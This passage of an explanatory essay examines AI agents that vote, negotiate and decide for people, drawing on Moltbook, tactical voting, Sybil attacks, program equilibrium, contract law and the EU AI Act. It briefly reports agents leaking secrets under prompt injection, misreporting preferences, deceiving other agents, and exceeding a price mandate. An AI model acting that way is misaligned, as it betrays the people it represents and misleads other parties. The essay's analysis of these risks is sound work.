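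Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people had intervened. Moltbook's agents normally woke at regular intervals of four hours or more, but a person could prompt one at any time. For each agent, Li calculated a score by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours give about 1.4. Li treated a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence.

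Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked influenced by people and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li treats this as confirmation of the method. It shows that irregular agents tended to have attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the posts. A person could also dictate posts that an agent published on a regular schedule.

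The agents also had little back-and-forth. About 94% of comments were replies to a post rather than to another comment. Agents that looked autonomous returned one another's comments 23 times less often than people do on social networks. For comparison, *Form Without Function* (2026) cites research finding that people who start a Reddit discussion take part in it about 30% to 40% of the time.

Much of the content was repetitive. An earlier analysis that Li cites found that about a third of messages copied viral templates. Four accounts, apparently working together, wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened. Posts that followed suggestions in Moltbook's instruction file got 4.9 times as much engagement as other posts, so the platform's designers had some influence even when no owner was typing.

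*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, also found shallow conversations and templated content. It cautions that some posts may have come from people. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) concludes that Moltbook is best understood as a hybrid of people and AI. That seems right, and it makes the site poor evidence that agents can form a society by themselves. The most popular threads have been less dramatic than the early headlines. According to a New York Times feature in The Indian Express, they mostly concern technical matters such as software bugs and what agents are allowed to access.

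### What tests of a single agent would have missed

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". But some of the failures in these experiments would probably have shown up in careful tests of one agent. Asking a model thirty times to name a copy of some code would show that it often gives the same name. Showing it the senior doctor's recommendation, with and without the note about experience, would probably show that it defers to the senior doctor. Giving it only the financial part of a consulting job could show whether it overlooks the people affected.

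The preference for M is harder to predict. Researchers can measure how one agent responds to each possible memory, but they also need to know how often each memory arises, and that depends on the other agents. A forecast based on Llama 3.1's second choices would have slightly favoured Q, yet every group settled on M.

Some effects appear only when agents interact. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but four agents with the same facts divided among them usually chose wrongly, and testing one agent alone would not reveal this. Such a test also could not show that agents stop emailing a colleague who objects. A test with a scripted rival might reveal that an agent is willing to sabotage others or fix prices, but whether a conflict ends in a truce depends on how all the agents respond. *Who Is the Influencer?* leaves open whether tests outside the group could predict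 which model will steer it.

The owners in the block of sixty flats would therefore need to test their agents together, using the models and instructions they had chosen. They would also need to repeat the test when those changed, because a stronger model or a few agents that hold to one position could shift what the whole group does.

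## Which design features mattered across the cases

Sixty owners who tested their agents together would still have to choose the rules their agents work under. Such rules have varied a good deal across the cases so far.

| Case | AI's role | How views enter | What combines them | Who can correct the result | Main observed weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Mediator | People write opinions and critiques | Predicted rankings, then real ones, under the Schulze method | Participants, by critique and vote | People never question one another |
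| Habermolt | Representative | Interview or stored memory | Agents write and rank statements; Schulze method | Users, at any time | Opinions sound alike and users rarely correct them |
| Project Deal and Project Swap | Representative | Short interview | Trades between agents | Nobody during Project Deal's trading | Weaker models got worse results; agents knew too little about tastes |
| MIT competition | Representative | Written prompt | Bargaining in pairs | Entrants, but only between rounds | Agents revealed their limits under prompt injection |
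| Diella | Minister in title; real role unclear | Bids and tender criteria | Unclear | Unclear; Rama has promised manual checks | Heads of the agency that runs it face a corruption investigation |
| Proxy IQ | Adviser | Company filings and other research | Staff apply written rules or judge each case | Staff, before the vote | Staff can't compare its summaries with outside research |
| RealPage | Adviser, or decider under auto-accept | Landlords' private records | Statistical models recommend rents | Landlords, with extra effort | Users' rents looked coordinated |
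| Debate panels | Adviser | One question goes to several models | A vote, with or without discussion | Whoever asked the question | Models share mistakes |
| Groups of agents | Peers | Instructions and facts given to each agent | Repeated dealings, votes or a summariser | Often nobody until the end | Groups missed facts that one member held |

Most of the designs, better and worse alike, let somebody correct the result, so the timing of the correction may matter more. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had to vote on a statement before it counted, while a Habermolt user has to go back and look for what her agent has already posted.

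Few of the cases gave anyone a reason to cheat. The Habermas Machine's participants made no binding decisions, and Project Deal's traders were colleagues selling cheap goods. Two cases had higher stakes. The MIT competition rewarded winning, and one entrant used prompt injection. Albanian public contracts are worth a lot of money, and prosecutors suspect that people rigged tenders. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but trials where people have little reason to cheat are probably a poor guide to a vote on a $49,000 repair charge. The features below matter mainly when people have something to gain by lying, voting twice or breaking a promise.

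### Ballots that misstate what people want

Suppose a board of five ranks the roof (A), the pipes (B) and the lift (C). It uses a Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Three members rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C. The roof gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points and the pipes get 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so the roof wins.

The two members who prefer the pipes could pretend to like the roof least and report B, C, A. The roof would then lose 2 points, and the pipes would win by 7 to 6. If the other three also pretended to like the pipes least and reported A, C, B, the roof would get 6 points, the lift 5 and the pipes 4. The lift would finish one point behind the roof, even though all five members like it least.

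The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no better way of counting rankings removes this problem completely. It covers any rule that always picks a single winner without using chance, gives each of three or more options some way to win, and doesn't let one voter always decide the result. Under every such rule, a voter can get a result she prefers by misstating her ranking in at least one situation. The theorem doesn't cover drawing one ballot at random, which few boards would accept for choosing a roof, or a majority vote between two options.

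Some rules are still harder to exploit than others. The Schulze method would prevent the trick above, because three of the five members still rank the roof over each alternative. But voters can exploit it in other cases. In the earlier example with nine people, X won although three people ranked Y, Z, X. If those three had reported Z, Y, X, five of the nine ballots would have put Z first. Z would have won, and the three would have got their second choice instead of their last.

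A person who wants to gain by misreporting her preferences has to guess how her neighbours will vote and then work out which false ranking helps. This is easier for an AI agent that can estimate the other ballots. With five options there are only 120 possible rankings, so the agent could calculate the result of submitting each one almost instantly.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote tactically in elections with 5 to 21 voters. The networks had only partial information, such as the number of first-place votes for each candidate. They learned to exploit the Borda count but had much less success with instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, although a voter who knew every ballot could have exploited it too. Two rules that compare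 candidates in pairs were the hardest to exploit overall. The researchers didn't test the Schulze method, but it always chooses from the winners under one of those two rules, so it may be fairly resistant as well.

Those networks were trained only to vote tactically, so they are weak evidence about a language model that votes as one task among many. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for language models built from 600 small elections. For each election, software finds every false ballot that would help the voter. The paper reports baselines but no results for any model. When a helpful false ballot exists, a voter choosing ballots at random would cast one 22% of the time, so a model would have to do better than that to show any skill.

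The closest evidence on language models comes from a related problem, matching people to places such as jobs or nursery spots. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had five agents apply for five places. Every agent knew everyone's preferences.

- Under deferred acceptance, a nursery holds on to its best applicant so far but can still replace that child if a higher-priority one applies. A parent therefore loses nothing by listing her true favourite first. In the settings that allow a comparison, agents reported their true rankings 95% of the time. People in an earlier experiment did so about 55% of the time.
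- Under the Boston mechanism, each round's places are final. A parent who tries for a popular nursery and fails may find her second choice already full, so it can pay to list a safer nursery first. Agents often misreported under this rule, and those who did mostly got a place they liked at least as much.

Agents therefore seem to be more honest than people when honesty benefits them, and quite willing to misreport when it doesn't. People also misreport under the Boston mechanism, but in earlier experiments they often chose the wrong false ranking. Under a more complicated version of deferred acceptance, the agents' false reports often backfired. The experiment used only two models, and agents outside a laboratory would rarely know everyone's preferences.

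Hoshino and colleagues also let agents arrange the matches by talking. They called a result stable if no applicant and nursery would both rather have had each other. When software paired the agents at random for each conversation, no setting had stable results in more than 60% of runs, compared with at least 86% in every setting under deferred acceptance. Letting applicants choose whom to talk to helped, but usually not enough to reach the rates seen under deferred acceptance. This supports the idea behind Cognizant's arbiter, that agents can discuss the options while fixed code settles the outcome.

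A platform could forbid agents to vote tactically, but an owner could then mislead her own agent. If she falsely says that she likes the roof least, an agent that follows her stated preferences will cast the false ballot for her. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) argues that no guardrail can both really constrain an agent and leave its owner with no reason to lie to it while preserving everything the agent could do. It proposes that platforms use samples to estimate how much people gain by misleading their agents, and keep checking, because a single proof won't be enough.

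*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine's simulated election relies on inferred preferences. This may allow a different kind of manipulation, since a participant might shift the result by writing a more extreme opinion than she holds. Participants would still hold a real vote afterwards, but her exaggeration would have helped choose the drafts they voted on.

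### One person with many agents

Holliday and colleagues note that a single voter can almost never change an election with thousands of voters, so tactical ballots matter most in small groups. Extra voters, however, can change a vote of any size. If a vote stands at 55 to 45, adding 11 agents to the losing side lets it win 56 to 55. At 5,500 to 4,500, it takes 1,001 extra agents. Bribing that many people would be hard, but a short program could register that many accounts if nobody checked them.

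Someone who controls many agents could use them to cast many votes, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Moltbook claimed roughly 88 agents for every human account, which gives some idea of how easy this could be. The Schulze method protects against near-identical options, but not against duplicate voters.

Some institutions are already protected against people gaining extra votes by using several accounts. JPMorgan's votes depend on how many shares its clients hold, so dividing a holding among ten accounts adds no votes. The block of flats has a list of its sixty owners and can issue one voting key per flat. A website that anyone can join has no comparable list of eligible voters.

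Proof of personhood is meant to fill that gap. It checks that each account belongs to a different living person, without necessarily revealing that person's identity to the website. An issuer might inspect passports, scan irises or have everyone attend events held at the same time, since nobody can attend two at once. Each person then receives one credential. With suitable cryptography, the credential can generate a different code for each vote. The voting software can reject a second ballot with the same code, but can't link a person's codes across different votes.

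Registration creates a privacy problem. To refuse someone a second credential, the issuer usually has to keep some trace of everyone it has already approved. If that trace comes from an iris scan and leaks, the person can't change her irises as she would a password. If the design is poor, or a government can force the issuer to cooperate, someone may be able to connect codes to names and learn how people voted. Simultaneous in-person events require less stored data, but they exclude people who can't travel. Passport checks exclude people without papers.

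A credential also doesn't prove that its holder controls the agent using it, because people can lend or sell credentials. It doesn't make agents independent either, since sixty agents with different verified owners can still make the same mistakes if they run on one model. How much checking is appropriate depends on the stakes: an email address may be enough for a vote on the colour of the lobby, while a public vote on taxes would justify more intrusive checks.

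### Promises that other agents can check

Honest people with one vote each may still fail to cooperate if they can't rely on one another's promises. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who submit computer programs to act for them. The programs run on a shared computer, and each can read the other's code before choosing what to do.

Lee and Moss, the landlords from the rent example, show how this can make a promise credible. Both would earn more at $1,600 than at $1,500, but each gains by undercutting the other, so they both end up charging $1,500. Now suppose that each submits this program:

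*If the other program is identical to this one, charge $1,600. Otherwise, charge $1,500.*

The programs match, so both charge $1,600. If Lee instead submits a program that always charges $1,500, Moss's program detects the difference and charges $1,500 as well. Lee then earns $150,000 instead of $153,600. Neither landlord can gain by changing only his own program, which makes the pair of programs an equilibrium. The landlords don't need a contract or any past dealings with each other.

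It isn't always good when agents can make binding promises to one another. If landlords' agents used them to agree on higher rents, tenants would pay more. But the same program could help two neighbours split the cost of a repair that neither would risk paying for first.

Requiring an exact copy is fragile, because one extra space in Lee's version would break the match. Researchers have therefore designed programs that simulate each other or look for a proof of what the other will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation-based programs need a shared source of random numbers to reach the full range of outcomes that Tennenholtz found.

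Language models don't readily meet the theory's assumptions. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads the rule above. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even seeing a model's internal states wouldn't reliably reveal its intent. An agent's actions also depend on its instructions, its memory and often some randomness, so two agents running on the same model may behave differently. Moss would also have to know that the program Lee shows him is the one that will run, which a shared computer can guarantee but two companies' private servers can't.

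An agent could avoid much of this by writing a short program, showing it to the other side and letting the program act. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such programs. The programs played several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the landlords' problem. Models read the code of 239 strategies and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. With comments and revealing class names removed, the best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

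The researchers then had agents write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new version, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to deceive, and only those agents wrote programs with feints, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, so a stronger model might gain more by deceiving a weaker one.

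One misreading in eight would be too many for a binding contract, though newer models probably read code better. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces formal proofs with language models that read one another's programs, and accepts some error. This makes the idea easier to apply, but Moss could no longer be certain that his program would respond correctly to Lee's.

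### Comparing secrets without revealing them

Suppose a seller would accept $280,000 for a flat and a buyer could pay $300,000. Both want to know whether a deal is possible, but neither wants to name a figure first, so a trusted intermediary could help.

1. Each side sends its limit in encrypted form.
2. Software compares the two numbers.
3. It tells both sides only whether a deal is possible.
4. It deletes the limits.

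Even from this answer, the seller learns that the buyer can pay at least $280,000, and she could learn much more by asking repeatedly. If she started out knowing that the buyer's limit was between $200,000 and $300,000, she could submit $250,000, then $225,000 or $275,000 depending on the answer, and so on. After seven questions, she would know the limit to within $1,000. The intermediary therefore has to ration questions or hold each side to the number it submits.

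Both sides also have to trust that whoever runs the service won't read or sell the numbers, will run the version of the software they inspected and will delete the numbers as promised. Forethought suggests a trusted third party for ordinary negotiations and perhaps a cryptographically secure system with transparent code for important ones. A more ambitious version would let both sides verify that the hardware runs the right program and can't keep the data or leak it through a hidden channel.

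If the secrets are just two numbers, the parties can compare them without an operator. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two computers can exchange scrambled messages to find which number is larger without revealing either party's number to the other. These methods get much slower as the calculation grows, so they suit comparing two prices better than having a language model read sixty owners' private worries.

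For longer documents, Forethought describes an AI auditor. A roofing firm could let it read the firm's accounts and answer one agreed question, such as whether the firm can afford to honour a ten-year guarantee. The auditor would report its conclusion, whether it had seen enough data and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. The service would then delete the accounts. However, a language model with access to one side's secrets might be manipulated into revealing them, as happened to agents in the MIT competition. Software that can only compare two numbers doesn't carry this risk.

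Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* argues that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions. A buyer who hears that no deal was possible can't check this once the limits are gone. As a compromise, each side could keep a sealed, time-stamped copy of its own limit, which an auditor could open in a dispute.

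### Ranking the features by evidence

Evidence from real use exists for some of these features. It is strongest for competitors sharing an adviser, because it draws on rents in real buildings. The evidence that users rarely correct their agents is weaker, because it comes from one small website where little was at stake. Moltbook shows that one person can run many agents, but not that duplicate agents have changed an important decision. None of this evidence comes from random assignment, so it can establish that something happens more reliably than it can explain why.

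The best experimental evidence is for letting people critique and rank a mediator's drafts, and it comes from controlled comparisons with many participants. The evidence that a stronger model gets better terms for whoever it represents is also fairly good, but it comes from one company. Several studies support collecting answers privately before any debate. The evidence for fixed matching rules over free negotiation is weaker, since it comes from simulations with two models. The evidence that some voting rules resist tactical agents better than others is also weaker, because it comes mainly from specially trained networks.

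The evidence for proof of personhood, program equilibrium and confidential intermediaries is mostly theoretical, because none of the nine cases in the table tested them. Theory can still settle a narrow question. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves that opportunities for tactical voting exist, though not how often agents would find them in a real vote. A single duplicate vote can also decide a close result, such as 56 to 55, so an open vote with money at stake needs some limit on duplicates even if no one has yet tried to cheat.

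## Who answers for decisions made through AI agents

Some agents will make bad deals even under well-designed rules. Suppose the board of the sixty flats tells its agent to buy a roof for at most $220,000, with a ten-year guarantee. Overnight, the agent agrees with a roofing firm's agent to pay $250,000 for a roof with a five-year guarantee, and pays a non-refundable deposit of $60,000. Nobody on either side reads the terms until morning. The extra $30,000 comes to $500 per flat, and the owners want to know whether they have to pay it.

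### Two programs can make a binding contract

A person is bound by the transactions their software makes, whether or not anyone reviews them, under the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for US state laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. In Massachusetts, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*). UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a similar model law for countries in 2024.

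The board might instead argue that its agent disobeyed instructions. This argument can work when the agent is human. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human agent can bind her principal in two main ways. She has actual authority if the principal gave it to her. She has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that she had actual authority.

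DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes two cases that show how courts apply the second idea. In the first, Thomas Edison's record company sent a man to hire singers for recitals, with private orders to make their pay depend on the takings. He promised them ordinary fees, and the company had to honour the promise because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. In the second, a man with a company's email address took scrap railway cars and paid with a $115,757 cheque that bounced. The company didn't have to pay, because an email address alone isn't a good enough reason to believe that someone may buy railway cars for his employer.

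If the board had sent a human manager, it could therefore argue that the roofer had no good reason to think the manager was authorized to spend $250,000. This argument doesn't fit an AI agent well, because the law of agency presumes that the agent is a person or a company. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, its user still bears the consequences. So a board may find it harder to get out of a deal made by faulty software than one made by a disobedient employee.

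DeMott was writing about twenty years ago, and courts could still take a different view of today's agents. The drafters of the 1999 act assumed that a program could act only within its programming, but they foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt. There is little sign so far of courts excusing companies because their AI acted autonomously. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions Air Canada, which had to pay after its chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer.

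### When the other side should have known

An optional exception in UNCITRAL's model law would prevent the roofer from relying on the deal if the board could not reasonably have expected its agent to make it, and the roofer knew or should have known that the board didn't expect it.

If the agent had agreed to $2.5 million, the roofer should have noticed the extra zero. At $250,000 the exception probably wouldn't help the board, because the roofer couldn't see the board's limit. The first condition, that the board had no reason to expect such a mistake, may also become harder to meet as researchers publish more about how often agents fail.

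It is also unclear what the roofer "knew" if only its agent took part. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law says the drafters considered a rule on a user's state of mind. One suggestion was to infer it from how the user programmed the system and the circumstances in which she started it. The drafters left the question to judges. If the roofer had told its agent to use prompt injection, a judge could treat that instruction as evidence of what the roofer intended. If the agent came up with the trick itself, the case would be harder. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that an agent can do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them, but that the agent isn't a legal person and its user may be hard to hold liable.

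### Who pays for the loss

Even if the contract binds the board, someone else may ultimately have to cover the $30,000. The board could sue a human manager who had ignored her instructions. An AI agent has no money and "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, so the board would have to try to recover the money from a person or company.

The board's most obvious claim is against the developer. UNCITRAL leaves such claims to other law, which often means the board's contract with the developer. If that contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees of $1,200, the board can't recover much. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, makes software producers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. This includes defects that arise from what a system learns after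 its release. But the directive compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover the purely financial loss from an overpriced roof.

The platform where the agents met could set its own rules for dividing losses between its users. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute hasn't approved, offers several versions of such rules. One version treats a result as unexpected if it departs from the limits the user gave her agent, so the roof deal would qualify. Under another, only limits written into the shared contract count, so the deal might not qualify. The first would protect the board at the expense of a roofer who couldn't see the limit, and neither would make the platform pay.

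The association will most likely owe the roofer the full price and recover little from anyone else. Existing law is fairly clear about who is bound, but it offers much less help to people whose agents serve them badly.

### Loyalty to one side and honesty to the other

A human agent usually owes her principal loyalty and has to avoid conflicts of interest. If the developer of the board's agent earned a 2% commission from roofers, it would get $5,000 from the $250,000 deal and $4,400 from one at $220,000, so it would earn $600 more if the board overpaid. A human buyer's agent would normally have to disclose such an arrangement.

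Desai and Riedl find that these duties are missing from current methods of aligning AI with human values, and argue that developers should add them. They want to use the law of agency as a list of harms to prevent, not to have courts treat software as if it were a human agent. They would prevent some of these harms with ordinary code. For example, a bank's payment software could reject any payment above $20,000 unless two board members enter a code. That would have stopped the $60,000 deposit, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from agreeing to the price, which may bind the board before it pays anything.

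European proposals address conflicts of interest more directly. *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023) describes a 2023 draft that covered these conflicts, the protection of consumers' digital assistants from manipulation, and the disclosure of the assistants' preset parameters. The European Law Institute adopted its final rules in April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules are models for legislators and don't bind anyone yet.

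An AI agent could be perfectly loyal to its client and still cheat the other side. For human lawyers, the American Bar Association's model rules set a compromise. A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but what a client would accept doesn't ordinarily count as such a fact. She may therefore falsely claim that $250,000 is her client's lowest price, but may not say that the client's roofs never leak if she knows they do. If AI agents followed the same rule, they could still overstate their limits, and some good deals would fail. A stricter rule would let an agent refuse to reveal a limit but never let it state a false one.

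Anthropic has reportedly been asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. This comes from NDTV Profit's summary of the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026), which cited two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment. Nobody has published the advice or said which rules the company will adopt, so this is evidence of what Anthropic is considering, not of how its agents will behave.

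Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that the company's researchers compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass a licensing exam. The researchers suggested that agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether each agent has understood its client. Someone would have to choose the pass mark for that test, and it may need to depend on the decision. In Project Swap, agents agreed with their principals about which of two books was better 61% of the time, which may be accurate enough for choosing books but too low for decisions about a roof.

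### When to ask, and what a mandate should reveal

One unnamed source also said that Anthropic was considering how often agents should check with their users. A simple approach is to compare the cost of asking with the expected cost of a mistake. Suppose a question takes five minutes of a board member's time, worth $5. If there is a 5% chance that the agent is about to waste $15 on the wrong chair, the expected loss is 75 cents and it should go ahead. If there is a 1% chance that it is about to waste a $60,000 deposit, the expected loss is $600 and it should ask. But an agent may misjudge its chance of being wrong. Fixed limits on price and on actions that can't be undone are cruder but don't depend on the agent's judgement.

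Those limits could go into the kind of signed mandate that Anthropic has explored, according to one person close to the company. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares such a mandate to the *mandat* in French law, under which one person authorizes another to act in her name, but only within the powers she grants. The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent isn't a person.

Still, a mandate could change the result of the roof dispute if the roofer had to read it before closing. A roofer who had seen a limit of $220,000 couldn't claim to believe the board would expect to pay $250,000. But a roofer who sees the limit will also ask for all of it. The board could avoid this by splitting the mandate into public and private parts. The public part would say the agent may discuss roofs but two board members must sign any contract, and the private part would contain the price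 limit. The roofer would then know that no deal was final without the signatures, and the board would keep its bargaining position.

In April, Anthropic said that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". This is too strong about the validity of contracts, which American law has covered for decades, but much closer to the truth about loyalty, honesty and mandates.

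### Decisions that bind people who never agreed

Someone who dislikes these risks can refuse to use an agent, but she can't opt out of a decision by her city, so public bodies need stricter rules. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists twelve guiding principles for automated decisions, including that decisions be traceable, come with reasons and not limit access to justice, and that people review the significant ones.

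Suppose the owner on the fifth floor applies for a disability grant and an AI system recommends refusing it. "We found no medical letter" is a useful reason because she can send the letter again, whereas "Your application scored 54" doesn't tell her what to challenge. A language model can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what caused its recommendation. The city should therefore record which rule it applied and which documents it relied on, so that someone else can check them.

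An appeal needs to go to someone with the time and power to change the result, preferably before the decision takes effect, because winning an appeal does little for a tenant who was evicted six months earlier. The city must also accept applications by post, by phone or in person so that people without an agent don't lose out. People with better agents may still send better appeals, so the city may have to offer free help to everyone else.

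A named official should answer for each decision. Giving software a title, as with Diella, doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody can discipline software or make it explain itself to a court. The official also needs enough time to consider each decision. Someone who signs 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and would mostly be taking the blame for the software.

### What the EU AI Act covers and when

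EU data protection law already gives people some protection when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can often still contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The EU AI Act adds duties that depend on a system's purpose.

- Since February 2025, it has banned certain uses, including manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm.
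- Since August 2026, developers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- The main duties for high-risk systems come later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts.

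High-risk uses include deciding who gets essential public benefits, helping courts or arbitrators apply the law, making decisions about workers' terms of employment, and influencing how people vote in elections or referendums. Developers must design these systems to keep logs and allow human oversight, and those who use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. A person harmed by a decision can ask what part the system played in it.

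The system that decides the disability grant would probably count as high-risk, and so might an employer's agent that decides what salary to offer. An agent that haggles over a roof wouldn't, and neither would most systems that award public contracts, recommend rents or advise on shareholder votes, although competition law may apply to the rent recommendations. An AI mediator might count if a government used it to influence a referendum, but it is less clear whether it would if the government only wanted citizens to find common ground.

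The act is also poorly suited to cases where both sides use agents. Its duty to disclose AI protects people who deal with a machine, but only agents took part in the roof negotiation. Its duties for those who use AI systems don't apply to someone using an agent for purely personal purposes. Most of the act covers AI systems one at a time, but the Cooperative AI Foundation argued in 2024 that tests and policies must also address what happens when systems interact.

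### One update, millions of representatives

If one company's model represents millions of people, the company can change in a single day how all of them negotiate. Suppose ten million tenants use the same model to negotiate their rent, and an update makes it give in slightly sooner, costing each tenant $5 a month. Together they would lose $600 million a year, but each would lose only $60 and might never notice, particularly since people in Project Deal showed no clear preference for the stronger model's deals.

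Ten million human agents would also make mistakes, but not all at once and in the same direction. In voting, an update that made AI agents more likely to read a vague preference as support could change the results of many close votes without any voter having changed her mind.

Weinberg warns that public bodies face a similar risk when they rely on a few private suppliers, which can discontinue a product or change how it behaves. A provider could reduce the risk by announcing updates in advance, running each new version on a fixed set of test negotiations and publishing what changed. It could also let people keep the old version for some months, though they would then keep its security flaws too. A signed mandate wouldn't help much if it didn't specify which model would carry it out.

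### Who controls the agents, and who checks them

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want people to have agents they control. They fear agents controlled by the big platforms would increase surveillance and make it harder to switch to a competitor. Their plan requires public access to computing power and capable models, open technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out rivals. The 2023 European draft would have supported this plan by forbidding traders to block consumers' assistants.

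The main drawback is that users have to pay for the computing, install security fixes and notice when the agent goes wrong. They may also take on more legal responsibility, because UNCITRAL's guide treats control over a system's settings as one sign of who is responsible for what it does. The owner of flat 12 might have an agent that better serves their interests but no company to sue if it fails.

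Weinberg favours open-source public platforms for deliberation. Outsiders could inspect the code, and no supplier could withdraw it. Such platforms would need years of steady funding and technical staff whom governments struggle to hire. A public platform could also give the government in power more influence over how citizens' views reach it, so it might be better for an independent body to run the platform.

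Identifying agents and logging their actions would make it easier to find out who was behind a bad deal. The Cooperative AI Foundation regards identifying agents and tracking their behaviour as preconditions for governing them. MIT Computational Law Report's *Agentic AI Systems* describes a project to test whether a standard interface could link each agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company. The main drawback is that logs can expose private information. A full log of the roof negotiation would contain the board's limit, and a log of a salary negotiation might mention someone's illness or debts. The parties could seal their logs and open them only in a dispute, but this would make it harder to spot a problem that slightly affects thousands of deals.

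Independent audits could find such problems. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether tools that summarise public input preserve minority views as well as people do, and would keep any tool that fails out of public use. Buyers must also insist on the right to inspect the tool, a right that public bodies often give up. Good audits are slow and expensive. If an audit takes six weeks and the developer updates its model every month, the published result will always describe an old version. Auditors could rerun a short set of tests after each update and save the full audit for major changes.

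### Should some decisions stay with people?

These proposals all try to make AI decisions better or easier to challenge, but some people think certain decisions should stay with humans however good the AI becomes. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. Unlike a human judge, an AI system that sent people to prison could not stand trial itself, even if it made fewer mistakes.

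In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) is sceptical of a general right to have a human decide, and thinks people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 6% of valid grant applications and an AI system wrongly refuses 2%. Keeping the officials would mean 400 more people wrongly refused for every 10,000 valid applications, and it seems hard to justify that to them on the grounds that a human made the decision.

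The argument from results is strongest when people agree on what counts as a mistake and can correct it. It is weaker for questions such as whether the lift matters more than the pipes, where there may be no error rate to measure. Consent can help there, but mainly when the person who consents also bears the consequences. The owner of flat 12 can let an agent choose her kettle, but if 31 of the 60 owners let an AI system choose every repair, the other 29 have to live with its choices too. Consent also means little if the only alternative is a six-month wait for a human.

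The role-reversal argument also has weaknesses. A wealthy official who decides housing benefit claims will probably never need the benefit herself, so she could face the same judgement only in theory. The argument seems more convincing for criminal trials than for routine payments.

Judging by results also requires a comparison. If the city gave every application to the AI system for ten years, it would no longer know how well officials would have done, and might have nobody left who could do the job. The city could instead give officials a random 5% of applications. With the error rates above, 500 of 10,000 valid applicants would go to an official, and about 20 more of them would wrongly lose their grants than if the AI system had decided. That is a real harm, but the city would be able to find out if the system got worse, and to replace it.
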